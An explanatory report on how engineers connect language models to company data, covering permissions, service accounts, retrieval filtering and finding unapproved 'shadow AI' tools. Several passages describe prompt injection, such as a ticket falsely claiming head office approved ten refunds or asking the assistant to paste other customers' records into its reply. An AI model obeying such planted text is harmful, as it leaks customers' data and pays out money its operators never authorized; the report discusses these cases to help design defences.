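# Oversight Duties of the People Who Connect AI Models to Company Data

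## Who connects models to company data, and what a connection is made of

A large language model, the kind of AI behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no information about a particular company's customers, contracts or stock until someone connects it to the systems that hold it. Once connected, the model can answer questions from internal documents, look up orders, sort incoming mail and, if its permissions allow, change records or move money. Three parties are involved. The vendor supplies the model or a product built on it. The deploying organization uses the model in its work. The integrator, a person or small team on the payroll or under contract, builds the connection and usually looks after it. The connection consists of the instructions the model receives, the data it can search, its tools and logins, the events that start it and the logs it leaves.

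Real arrangements involve more parties. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists model developers, platform providers, tooling providers, system providers, deployers and end users in its guidance for companies that use such systems, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). One organization can have several of these roles. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organizations and other actors. They warn that responsibility and liability fragment when many organizations jointly produce a system. Because their map's unit is the organization, it does not show the employee who connects a model to a customer database. The EU AI Act's legal roles of provider and deployer do not neatly match that employee's job either.

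### Three kinds of integrator

The interview study *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) gives some idea of the work. Its 19 participants, at organizations from startups to Fortune 500 companies, built existing models into products by writing prompts and connecting software. They did not do basic model research or alter the models' design. Six worked mainly on search and question answering, and four on dialogue systems. The researchers recruited through professional networks, social media and industry conferences, so they probably missed people like the support lead or accountant who builds an automation on the side.

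The most familiar integrator is a data or IT engineer employed by the company. This person typically chooses which model to call, writes the instructions and tools, and picks the folders to index. More senior people decide whether the company should use AI for the job at all, and on which data. In IMDA's example of how a company might divide the work, board members, executives and department heads set permitted uses and limits on data access, and the cybersecurity team sets baseline security rules. At the drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, the approval process depends on how much freedom the model gets. IMDA describes a five-level scale there, in which projects at the lowest levels get a light review and those at higher levels go to the company's enterprise architects.

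An outside contractor makes much the same technical choices, but works under a contract that someone else may have negotiated and with access that the client grants. The client decides the scope, the budget and who maintains the connection afterwards. Maintenance is easy to neglect because the instructions and logins stay in place when the contractor leaves. IMDA advises organizations to specify in the contract each party's obligations on security, performance and data protection.

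Office workers also build automations with low-code tools, which let them assemble a process from menus and plain-language instructions. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* reported in February 2026 that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies had active agents built with such tools. An agent is a model set up to take several steps and use tools without a person directing each one, such as an assistant that finds an order, checks the returns policy and drafts a reply. Microsoft took the figure from its own telemetry for November 2025 and counted an agent as active if it was in production and had run, or engaged with a user, at least once in 28 days. The figure therefore shows how widely the practice has spread among large firms, but very little about how much work these agents do.

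The office worker decides almost everything about the automation, often without thinking of these choices as decisions about access. The company's administrators can restrict which data employees may open to an app, and the vendor sets the defaults. Coding agents further widen the group of people who can connect models to company data. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a future in which anyone who can operate a computer could commission a private tool without learning to program, provided that agents can turn ordinary requests into specifications, check their own work and keep the tool running. Those conditions cover much of what the engineer does now, but not the setting of permissions. As *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out, a coding agent can install packages, schedule scripts and call outside services with all the rights of the person who runs it, without the IT department's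 involvement.

### One request, from trigger to log

The running example is an invented distributor with 800 staff. Its one integrator is an engineer in the IT department. The distributor's AI assistant reads 2,000 support tickets a day, searches 200,000 internal documents and a database of 120,000 customers, and can issue refunds. The head of customer service asked for the assistant and sets the refund policy. The head of IT holds the administrator rights. The model comes from an outside vendor.

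Suppose a customer writes at night that a pallet of tiles arrived broken and asks for a refund. The ticket's arrival is the trigger that starts the process, without anyone at the distributor pressing a button. The integrator chooses which events count as triggers and what information is passed along with them. This step already involves a choice about logins. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code tool for building agents, an event trigger can run only on the credentials of the person who built the agent. The builder gets a warning before publishing because, as Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* explains, people who use the agent may then reach data and systems they aren't authorized to access.

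Along with the ticket, the software sends the model its instructions, a standing text that describes the assistant's job, its tone and the refund policy. The integrator writes the text, and the head of customer service supplies the policy. Instructions influence what a model does, but it may not follow them. IMDA therefore prefers limits that ordinary software enforces, so if the assistant should never use a certain tool, the integrator should block the tool rather than rely on an instruction not to use it.

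The data search comes next, and it works differently for documents and databases. For documents, the usual method is retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts each document into short passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the lists in an index. When a ticket arrives, the software converts the query the same way, finds the nearest passages and gives them to the model. Before any text reaches the model, the software can filter out documents that the user isn't allowed to open.

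To answer a question such as how many open orders a customer has, a system must query a database, because no passage of text contains the answer. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) says the system must identify the customer, match the name to a single customer number, check access, pick the right tables, write and run the query, and summarize the result. If it matches the name to the wrong number, it can produce a valid query about the wrong customer. Ahmed argues that the permission checks belong outside the model, so that nothing the model writes can widen the data it is allowed to see.

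Ahmed ran a small test, with synthetic data, 21 questions and four access roles, to compare a version that ran each query directly with one that added such checks. The direct version broke the access policy seven times, and the checked version never did. A design without checks was certain to fail on questions that called for a refusal, so the result does not show how often real systems leak. The more useful finding may be that both versions scored 90% on answer correctness, so the checks did not make the answers worse. At the distributor, the integrator chooses the folders and tables, and the administrators of those systems set the permissions on them.

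The software then sends everything it has gathered to the vendor's model in one call. The vendor runs the model and decides when to change it. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Supply Chains* that an upstream update can break what others have built on a model, and that they may be unable to reverse the effect. The integrator has little control beyond choosing among the versions on offer.

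The model returns text, which may be an answer or a tool call. A tool call consists of the name of a function that the integrator has made available and the details it needs, such as "issue refund" with an order number and an amount. The integrator's software executes the call and returns the result to the model, which may then call another tool. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) centers its definition of agentic computing on this loop. Many connections now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format through which models find and use outside tools and data.

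*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,436 MCP tools over 16 months, found that the share of downloads going to tools that change things, rather than only look things up, rose from 27% to 65%. Software development accounts for 90% of the downloads, so the trend in customer service could be different.

The action is the refund itself, which the payment system carries out under any ceilings the finance department has set there and any approval step the integrator has built in. Finally, several logs record what happened. The integrator decides what the connecting software stores, the vendor decides what its service records and shows to customers, and the payment system keeps its own entries. Joining these logs takes deliberate work. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues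 (2026) propose linking each action to the identity of the agent that took it, and ask how to trace it back to a human authorization. If the distributor's refund tool shares a login with three other programs, the payment log will show little more than that login.

### Whose permissions the model uses

Every lookup and refund in this sequence runs under some login. One option is delegated access, where the model can access only what the person it is serving may access. Microsoft gives an example in its documentation for Graph, the interface software uses to reach data in Microsoft's cloud. An app with delegated permission to read all files, working for a user named Tom, can read only the files Tom could already open.

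The other option is a service account, a login that belongs to the software and carries its own permissions. With the same permission under its own identity, the same app can read every file in the organization. Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* describes such an app as having "fully unconstrained access" within the role it holds. Only two senior administrator roles in Microsoft's system can approve such permissions for Graph, so at the distributor the integrator would need to request them from the head of IT.

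Delegated access needs a person to delegate it, and no employee is signed in when the ticket about the tiles comes in at night. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* says the method is usually a poor choice for automation that must run without a signed-in user. IMDA's rule of thumb, that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, also helps less when a ticket starts the run. The distributor's assistant will probably use a service account, so its limits will depend on the permissions someone gave that account.

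The standard advice for granting permissions is least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the permissions its task needs. An app that displays a user's own profile, for example, needs permission to read the profile but not to edit it. This advice is harder to apply to agents, because the task may not exist until someone types it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. It needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, and needs no other access to the project. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions it needs change. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, but the integrator has to choose permissions in the meantime.

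That set determines the connection's reach, which is everything it could read, change or send, whether or not it ever does. The ticket about broken tiles concerns one customer and one order. With a broad service account, the assistant handling it can reach all 120,000 customer records and all 200,000 documents, and can issue any refund the payment system will accept from its login.

Reach matters most when someone tries to misuse it, and the simplest way to try is prompt injection, which means placing text in a document, message or web page that a model wrongly treats as instructions. The customer with the tiles might add a line to the ticket stating that head office has approved refunds on the last ten orders. The model receives the integrator's instructions and the customer's ticket together, as text, and may act on either. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this vulnerability is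 hard to remove because injected instructions work by the same mechanism that makes agents useful. Agents are useful partly because they adjust to what they find, including the documentation of their own tools. An injected instruction differs from legitimate guidance in where it came from and how far it changes the task, but current systems have trouble establishing the source of an instruction.

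### Three senses of "responsible"

Suppose the refund for the tiles goes to the wrong customer. The integrator was responsible for building the lookup that matches tickets to customers. The head of customer service, who asked for the assistant, may have to answer for the error by explaining to the executives what happened and why the arrangement seemed acceptable. Legal liability is separate. The distributor still owes its customer the money, and its contract with the vendor largely determines whether it can recover any of the loss.

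People use the one word for all of these, which hides the differences. IMDA describes how PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, separated the first two when it built an agent system to draft internal reports. An internal development team designs, builds and monitors the system. A "use case owner" remains accountable for its responsible use and for ensuring that human oversight is in place. A risk team advises on controls, and the people who use the drafts check and approve them. Dividing roles this way does not determine legal liability. Companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do whether or not they follow IMDA's framework, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

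PwC could divide the work among four groups. At the distributor, one engineer does the design, testing, monitoring and a fair amount of the security work, but cannot approve the assistant's permissions or decide what the company should use it for.

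## Finding the AI use that nobody approved

The distributor's engineer built the support assistant, but other AI that the engineer doesn't know about may already be reading the same customer records. Examples include a note-taking app that a sales manager connected to the company mailbox, or a script that someone in accounts wrote with a coding agent. Any use of AI at work that the employer has not approved is usually called shadow AI, including the use of personal accounts and unapproved connections. An integrator cannot limit or test a connection without knowing that it exists, so the first step is to search for unapproved ones.

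It is hard to predict how much unapproved AI use the search will find. Most of the published figures come from companies that sell a remedy, and people often misquote the best-known one.

### What Verizon's records count

Nearly all the evidence is self-reported by employees. The main exception is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), for which the American telecoms company gathered security data from almost a hundred contributors. Its AI figures draw on activity on company devices and on data loss prevention software, which flags company data being sent to places the employer does not trust. The data are from 2025, so they predate the newest agents.

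Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15% the year before. It defined regular use as accessing an AI platform at least once every 15 days. The 45% includes both approved and unapproved use ("authorized or not", in the executive summary), so a company that gave every employee a licensed assistant in 2025 would have raised the figure without any unapproved use.

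The misquotation of the 45% figure starts in Verizon's own press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). The bullet points at the top give 45% as the level of unapproved "shadow AI", but the text further down correctly describes the rise from 15% to 45% as a rise in frequent use of AI tools.

A better measure of shadow AI is the share of users who reached AI platforms from work devices through non-corporate accounts, which was 67%. That share was down from 72% a year earlier, but the number of users had grown a great deal. If these percentages also hold for regular users, about 30% of all employees were using non-corporate accounts, up from about 11% the year before. Some of them broke no rule, because their employer allows personal accounts or has no policy. Even so, the employer generally cannot see what is in these accounts or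 close them when people leave.

Security vendors have published lower figures for personal accounts. DigitalXRAID cites Netskope research that found 47% of employees who use generative AI platforms do so through personal accounts. Quinn's *'Shadow AI' Use Is Threatening Enterprise Data Security* reports that Harmonic Security analyzed more than 176,000 prompts and found that 45% of sensitive AI interactions came from personal email accounts. Harmonic counted interactions, while Verizon counted people, so someone who uses the company's account all day and a personal one once a month could add to Verizon's figure while barely affecting Harmonic's.

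In the data loss records, shadow AI was the third most common non-malicious insider action, and its share had grown fourfold in a year. Source code was by far the most common type of data sent to outside AI models, followed by images and other structured data. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of the policy violations. These counts depend on what each company sets its software to detect. Such software can recognize code fairly easily but would probably miss a customer's complaint retyped from memory.

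Verizon also found that in the average company more than 15% of users had unauthorized AI extensions in their browsers. Many AI extensions collect the pages a person views and use them as context. Extensions matter more to an integrator than chat windows do, because an extension may read an internal customer page without anyone pasting anything.

### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys can reveal AI use that device records miss, such as a chatbot on a private phone. The results of four such surveys vary widely. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* covers a survey by the computer maker Lenovo, and IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) covers one by the security company BlackFog. PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations, published its own survey results in *Shadow AI Is Happening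 Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026). Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* is based on a survey from October 2025.

| Who paid | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees of large organizations worldwide | Using AI outside the influence and governance of the IT function | One-fifth to one-third |
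| BlackFog | 2,000 UK and US employees of companies with more than 500 staff | Using AI tools at work that the employer has not approved | 49% |
| PagerDuty | 1,250 office staff in four countries, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, excluding IT and technology roles | Ever having used AI at work while believing that company policy forbade it | 66% |
| Microsoft | 2,003 UK employees | Ever having used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% |

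Differences in question wording explain part of the gap. Microsoft's 71% includes anyone who ever tried an unapproved tool, while 51% did so every week. PagerDuty's question depends on what people believed about the rules, so its figure includes people who misread a permissive policy and excludes those who never knew a policy existed. Janke also describes the 66% as a share of office professionals in one place and a share of workers who have used AI in another. The second group is smaller, so applying the number to a whole workforce is risky.

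The choice of respondents probably matters more. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracks AI use among US employees through a panel recruited by random sampling. In August 2026, 53% of them used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. In BlackFog's sample, 86% used it at least weekly, and in Lenovo's, seven in ten used it at least a few times a week. These surveys evidently reached much heavier users than the average American employee. Even if every US employee who uses AI at work used an unapproved tool, the share would be only 53%, so PagerDuty's 66% and Microsoft's 71% could not hold for the US workforce as a whole.

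A university survey supports the lower level of use. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of workers, including the self-employed, used AI for work at least once a month, based on a survey of 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026. Gallup's figures differ sharply by industry, with daily use at 44% in technology and between 8% and 17% in seven of the ten industries it lists. A distributor with drivers and warehouse staff therefore probably has fewer AI users than a survey of office workers would suggest. Unapproved use, at least, seems to be lower in government too. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) puts it at 27% of government professionals.

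Some surveys ask managers about their employees' AI use. Workplace Insight's *Use of unauthorised AI sparks security and compliance concerns for businesses* (2026) reports on a poll of 500 UK managers, directors and executives, paid for by the design studio Studio Graphene, in which 48% knew or suspected that employees were using unapproved tools. The company Turbotic surveyed more than 1,000 senior decision-makers in UK businesses, and 51% feared that staff were putting confidential data into unauthorized tools, according to Decision Marketing's *Shadow AI 'out of control' in marketing departments*. These figures measure suspicion and worry, which can rise after a few news stories even if employees' behaviour doesn't change.

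The sponsors' interests influence which questions get asked and which result goes in the headline, though they don't make the answers false. BlackFog sells products that stop data from leaving a company. PagerDuty's article advises executives to steer staff toward "proven platforms", and Microsoft's quotes its UK chief executive on the merits of "enterprise-grade AI", which Microsoft sells. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject, later cited the 71% figure in a September 2026 warning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. Someone who sees the figure there could easily mistake it for the government's own finding.

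Integrators have reason to look at their own colleagues first. *It & telecoms workers most likely to use shadow AI* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,001 employees in the UK and US by TrustedTech, a technology company. IT and telecoms workers were the most likely to use unapproved tools, at 73%, followed by finance workers at 59%. Ignorance of the risks doesn't explain this well, since 84% of the IT and telecoms group said they recognized the security or privacy risks. The category may refer more to people in the IT and telecoms industry than to the IT department of a company like the distributor. Still, IT staff often have the widest permissions, so a tool running on an administrator's login can reach far more than one running on a salesperson's.

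In the same survey, 65% of decision-makers used shadow AI, compared with 31% of the employees below them, according to Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*. An inventory that leaves out executives would therefore miss some of the heaviest users, and probably some of the most sensitive documents.

### Pasting data and connecting tools

Suppose an employee at the distributor pastes the ticket about the broken tiles into a personal chatbot account and asks for a polite reply. The company has lost control of one customer's message. If the employee instead connects the support inbox to an unapproved summarizing tool, that tool can read all 2,000 tickets a day, and will keep reading them after the employee forgets about it. If it has write permission, it can also send replies. The tool is also exposed to prompt injection, because strangers write the tickets.

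Most of the survey evidence is about employees pasting data into AI tools. In PagerDuty's survey, 34% of respondents had entered customer data into public AI tools and 43% had entered work correspondence. The figure for customer data was 40% in companies with fewer than 1,500 employees and 27% in larger ones. BlackFog found that a third of employees had shared research or data sets through unapproved tools, and more than a quarter had shared staff information such as names, payroll or performance.

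BlackFog's survey found that 51% of employees had connected or integrated AI tools with other work systems or apps without IT's approval or oversight, which is almost the only direct figure on such connections. Slightly fewer, 49%, used unapproved tools. If both percentages have the same base, some people must have connected approved tools in ways nobody approved, for example by linking a licensed assistant to a customer database. But "connected" could mean anything from showing an assistant a calendar to letting it change invoices, and IT Brief New Zealand gives no breakdown. One question in one sponsored survey is not enough for an integrator to estimate how many unapproved connections to expect, or how much they can reach.

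Personal agents make the distinction harder to keep. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse act through accounts that the user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reported that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases without being asked. They launched in September 2026, after BlackFog and PagerDuty had finished their surveys. People can also install such agents themselves. Advantex's *Shadow AI*, a supplier's article, treats OpenClaw, a personal agent formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, as shadow AI when employees bring it to work without approval.

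A salesperson at the distributor might connect such an agent to the work mailbox to chase unpaid invoices. The salesperson probably thinks of it as a private subscription, but it can read the company's customer correspondence and write to customers in the salesperson's name. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists unapproved actions taken with valid credentials among the risks of workplace agents. In the mail system's records, a message the agent sent may look much like one the salesperson typed. The NCSC warns that an attacker who exploits a flaw in an agent could gain the same data, services and privileges as the agent.

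### Taking an inventory

A sensible search starts with the company's existing records and ends with questions only staff can answer. At the distributor, the integrator will need help from the head of IT, who controls the sign-in system, and the finance department, which has the card statements. For each tool that turns up, the integrator should write down who owns it, what it does, what it can read and change, which login it uses and how to switch it off. It is easy to skip the last two, which are hard to work out in an emergency.

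The first place to look is the list of app permissions that staff have granted. When an employee clicks "allow" on an app that asks to read mail or files, the company's sign-in system normally records the app, the permissions and the person. An administrator can export this list and sort it, starting with apps that can write or send and those that can reach everyone's data. The distributor would find the sales manager's note-taking app this way, but not tools that staff paste text into or browser extensions that read pages the employee has already signed in to. Permissions granted inside other products, such as the ticket system or the place where developers store code, are usually on separate lists that someone has to check one by one. Some apps will also have names that don't suggest they use AI.

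Network and expense records come next. Firewall and web-filter logs show which company devices contacted the addresses of known AI services, and how often. They show little of the traffic's content, which is encrypted, and may not distinguish a personal account from a corporate one at the same service. They also miss phones on mobile data and, more importantly for an integrator, connections that run from one cloud service to another without touching the office network. The method is becoming less effective as ordinary websites add AI. Compare the Cloud's *What UK IT Managers Are Actually Doing About Shadow AI*, which draws on a discussion thread with 226 replies from IT managers, points out that the controls they describe assume AI is a separate site people visit, which fails once search itself is an AI interface.

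Card statements and expense claims can show subscriptions that are missing from the network logs, including those for tools that staff use only at home. Free tools won't appear there, and 58% of the people in BlackFog's survey who used unapproved tools relied on free versions. An app-store charge may also appear without the app's name, so finance has to ask for the receipt.

The third step is to look for API keys, the secret codes that let a program call an outside service. Scanning tools can search stored code, configuration files and servers for them, and an AI vendor's administrator page usually lists the keys issued under the company's account. This step might find the script from accounts if its author saved it on a shared server. A script on a laptop that uses a key from a personal account could be missed by both checks. A model that runs on the laptop needs no key, so there would be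 none to find.

While looking for keys to AI services, the integrator should also list the keys and service accounts that give access to the company's own systems. Nobody can keep a complete list of AI tools, but the distributor has one customer database, and its administrator can find out which logins can read it. If a login's owner can't explain what uses it, that login deserves a closer look whether or not AI is involved. This check finds tools that are missing from every list of AI services. It misses unapproved tools that use an ordinary employee's login or work from a spreadsheet exported earlier.

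Automation platforms are the fourth place to look. Low-code tools generally let an administrator see each automation, its owner, the systems it connects and when it last ran. The integrator should look for steps that call a model and for general-purpose steps that send data to any web address, since these can reach a model without being labeled as AI. Automations that belong to people who have left the company need particular attention because they may still run on old permissions. The company's administrator page won't list automations that staff built under private accounts.

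The integrator should ask staff last, when there is something specific to ask about. "This app can read your mailbox. What do you use it for?" is easier to answer truthfully than "Do you use unapproved AI?" The integrator should also ask about tasks, since people may not think of a meeting transcriber or a browser add-on as AI. Asking staff is often the only way to learn about AI use on personal devices. The International Bar Association's *Mitigating the risks of 'shadow AI'* notes that employees tend to use unapproved tools on their own devices, and that companies either don't ask third parties which AI they use or don't get a full answer. The integrator should therefore ask the distributor's outside bookkeeper and web agency the same questions.

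People can decline to disclose their AI use. In PagerDuty's survey, 39% said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than disclose it and risk being told to stop. Among those who used AI for work tasks, 29% were unsure whether their use was permitted, so some will leave things out because they don't know they should declare them.

All of these steps can miss AI features that a supplier may add to software the company approved years ago, with the permissions the software already has. DigitalXRAID counts these features among the blind spots, along with personal accounts and browser extensions. The integrator has to ask suppliers about them and read the notices of new features, so the inventory needs repeating. Checking new app permissions every month takes little time. Interviews take much longer, and one engineer may only manage them once or twice a year.

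### Bans, approved tools and amnesties

If an unapproved agent can send payments or read every employee's mail, the company should cut off its access the same day and discuss alternatives later. A general ban on unapproved AI is harder to defend. David Chismon of the NCSC argues that organizations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools", and the agency recommends reducing shadow AI rather than trying to eliminate it. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* reports the NCSC's view that where security policies cannot meet business needs, staff will probably keep adopting new services before anyone has assessed them. In Communications of the ACM, David Kuo, an executive director at the bank Wells Fargo, similarly argues against blocking because people will find ways around it.

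Surveys partly support this, although they record only what people say they would do. In a 2024 poll by the software company Software AG, nearly half of workers said they would not want to give up their personal AI tools even if their employer banned them. Senior staff may be no more obedient. Compare the Cloud's *Senior leaders drive shadow AI risk, not junior employees, TrustedTech research finds* reports that 28% of senior decision-makers would carry on despite a ban and possible discipline. A broad ban also makes the integrator's inventory less complete. If an employee moves from a work laptop to a private phone, their AI use disappears from the network logs while the company's data keeps leaving.

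The usual alternative is to give people an approved tool. Some demand is clearly unmet, since 28% of respondents in Microsoft's survey said their company provided no approved option. In BlackFog's survey, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight when no approved option existed. But 41% in Microsoft's survey said they chose their tool because they were used to it in private life, and an approved product won't automatically change that. BlackFog also found that 34% of respondents were using free versions of tools their company had approved. Hale (2026), in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*, reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month even as companies supply more AI.

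The IT managers' thread is more discouraging. According to Compare the Cloud, organizations that blocked tools and then supplied a safe alternative frequently found that staff rejected it and went back to unapproved tools. People who post in such a thread may have worse experiences than those who don't, and "frequently" is too vague to show how common the problem is. Still, the thread is one of the few accounts from people who tried supplying an alternative, while most of the advice in favor of doing so comes from vendors of approved tools. None of this evidence compares similar companies with and without an approved alternative, so the size of the effect is unknown.

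The failures probably occurred because the approved tool did less than the one it replaced. KPMG attributes shadow AI to tools that are faster, easier and less restrictive than the company's own. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users have spent less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work. An approved chatbot that cannot search the company's documents takes away much of that benefit, and employees who want it back may connect a tool to the documents themselves. The useful alternative is a quick way to get connections approved. If the accounts department can get a read-only link to the invoice table within a week, it has less reason to build its own.

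An amnesty is a set period in which staff can declare unapproved tools without punishment. The Australian government comes close to recommending one in *Manage unapproved AI use*, which says people need to feel safe to disclose their use of AI. The NCSC likewise asks for open dialogue about the tools staff want. Neither gives figures for how many more tools are disclosed as a result. The case for an amnesty rests mostly on people's reasons for hiding their AI use. In PagerDuty's survey, a third of those who used AI for work tasks would conceal it to avoid scrutiny from managers, and 48% of those who had used AI outside company policy had faced formal consequences such as warnings.

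The company should make this offer before it searches permissions and expense claims, or staff will reasonably suspect that it already has a list of offenders. The offer should promise that staff won't be disciplined for declaring a tool, but not that they can keep using it. It also can't excuse deliberate data theft or cancel any duty the company has to report a leak. Managers should declare their own tools first. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% believed that AI rules applied differently to leadership, and TrustedTech's figures on decision-makers suggest that leaders would have many tools to declare.

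Someone then has to decide which tools stay. In the IT managers' thread, the main obstacle in most organizations was that nobody would sign an AI policy, because signing it meant taking responsibility for the risk. The distributor's engineer can find the accounts department's script, describe what it reaches and recommend a safer version. The head of accounts and the head of IT should decide whether the department's need for the script justifies the remaining risk. The inventory should record their decision next to the tool's name.

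## Setting what the model may read and do

Once the support assistant is in the inventory, the integrator can decide what it may read and do. The integrator sets the identity it acts under, the data it can search, the tools it can use, the actions it can complete on its own, and how long its credentials last. It is easy to make all of these settings too permissive. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, observe that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires.

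### Whose identity the model acts under

Suppose a ticket to the distributor contains an instruction to look up other customers and put their details in the reply. If the assistant runs on a shared service account that can read the whole customer table, following the instruction once can expose up to 120,000 records. If the assistant has only the access of the customer who sent the ticket, the database will usually return just that customer's record. It could return two records if the customer has two accounts, or a stranger's record if the software matched the ticket to the wrong customer number.

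The choice of identity affects how much a successful attack can expose, but not how often attacks succeed. If one ticket in 100,000 misled the assistant (an invented rate), the distributor's 2,000 tickets a day would produce one misled run every 50 days. Under the service account, each of those runs could expose the whole table. Under delegated access, an attacker would have to impersonate each customer in turn and succeed once for each. Collecting the same table would therefore take as many successful runs as the distributor receives tickets in 60 days.

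Both figures are upper limits. A short reply can't hold 120,000 records, and a lookup tool may return only 50 rows at a time. But an assistant that can attach files or call web addresses could send out much more, so the integrator shouldn't rely on reply length as a safeguard.

The benefit also depends on whose permissions the assistant uses. If it works for a signed-in support employee, and every support employee may open every customer record, delegated access again lets the assistant reach all 120,000. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for clinics that addresses this problem. The assistant has no credentials of its own and inherits the permissions of the person asking. To see sensitive records, a doctor needs both the right role and an assignment to the patient. The distributor could similarly limit what employees reach through the assistant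 to customers with a ticket in their queue. That would be stricter than the employees' own access to the customer database, and some of them would probably complain.

Integrators still choose shared service accounts, often for understandable reasons. One login with one set of permissions can be set up in an afternoon, while delegated access needs a sign-in process and tests with several kinds of user. An old order system may offer only one login for all outside programs and no way to record which person is behind a request. Scheduled jobs, such as a nightly count of unanswered tickets, have no user present. A service account also keeps working when an employee leaves, and it returns the same results whoever makes the request, which makes faults easier to reproduce.

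These are good reasons to have a service account, but weaker reasons to share it among programs or let it read everything. A separate account for each connection takes little work to set up and makes the logs much easier to interpret. The distributor can get most of the benefit of delegated access for its tickets without a signed-in employee. When a customer writes through the web portal, the ticket software has a record of who signed in. It can request a temporary pass that covers only that customer number and attach it to the run, so the model never chooses the number. An ordinary email address is easy to forge, so tickets that arrive by email should get only general information.

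If the order system can't handle such passes, the integrator can put a small program in front of it. The program keeps the broad login and answers only requests that match the ticket's customer number. Somebody has to maintain and protect this program, but it doesn't take instructions from the text of a ticket.

### What the model can search

Document search can expose restricted text even when every folder has the right permissions. The software that builds the index usually reads the documents through a login with broad access and copies their passages. The index lacks the original permissions unless the integrator copies them too. An employee who cannot open the board's folder might then ask about plans for the Leeds depot and receive a paragraph from the board minutes. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing company AI, warns that search by similarity of meaning may bring up sensitive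 information that ordinary application permissions would have hidden.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three remedies, using the example of an insurance officer who may see one claim but not the next. The first stores access details with each passage and filters by them during the search. Most search products support this, but changing the rules can mean updating every passage, and complex rules are hard to express. The second puts restricted documents in a separate store. This gives strong protection but duplicates documents, and the number of stores grows quickly if many groups need different combinations. The third lets the search return everything and removes forbidden passages before the model sees them. It is the easiest to build but the weakest, because if the filter fails once, the model sees a forbidden passage.

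*Permit* (2026) lists redacting sensitive fields in the final answer as a common method, alongside filtering the retrieved documents. Redaction can catch an account number, but it may miss a confidential sentence such as "the depot will close in spring", which contains nothing that looks sensitive. By the time the answer is redacted, the model has also read the passage and may have used it elsewhere. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that an agent can expose information through the queries it writes, the details it passes to tools and the notes it saves to memory. A filter on the final answer would not inspect any of these.

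Thornton and colleagues specify that search software should first find the identifiers of possibly relevant documents, then check each against the access rules, fetch only the permitted ones, and pass those to the model. They also warn that if the software ranks documents by their content before checking permission, the ranking itself can reveal something. When documents are filtered early, users may get a poor answer without knowing that a better document exists. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that protections for retrieval commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality to some degree.

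Filters based on recorded permissions seem to work better than filters that rely on wording. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of this research, cites a test of 1,000 queries in which the database itself checked access to each row. Leakage between organizations sharing the database fell from 0.2% to zero. That is a difference of about two queries, so how the method works is a better argument for it than this result. The survey also cites a filter for confidential company information that caught only 74% of cases when users left out the project's name.

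Documents that pass any permission filter can still be untrustworthy. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that prompt injection can also come from a document the user is entitled to read. At the distributor, users are entitled to read every ticket, so any ticket could carry an injection.

Old permissions cause a different problem, because a filter that applies them correctly also reproduces their mistakes. For example, someone may have saved a salary spreadsheet in 2017 in a folder open to all staff. The file was exposed from the start, but it did little harm for years because a curious colleague would have had to know it existed and where to look. Once the company connects a model that can search everything, asking "what do warehouse managers earn?" is enough to find it. Before opening such a search to staff, the integrator should start with a few folders and search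 them for terms such as "salary", "dismissal" and "password".

Permissions also go out of date in the index. If an employee loses access to a folder on Monday and the software refreshes its copy of the permissions on Fridays, the employee can search the folder for four more days.

Models made many mistakes in a test of whether they could work out who should see which documents, a job that a company with 200,000 documents may want to give them. Thornton and colleagues ran the test on 105 synthetic clinic documents, using seven configurations of six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models picked the right sensitivity category for 78% to 86% of the documents, but correctly reproduced the list of roles allowed to read a document for only 23% to 80%. When the access check used the models' labels, it allowed between 9 and 64 combinations of person and document that it should have blocked,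 and blocked between 26 and 100 of the 259 it should have allowed.

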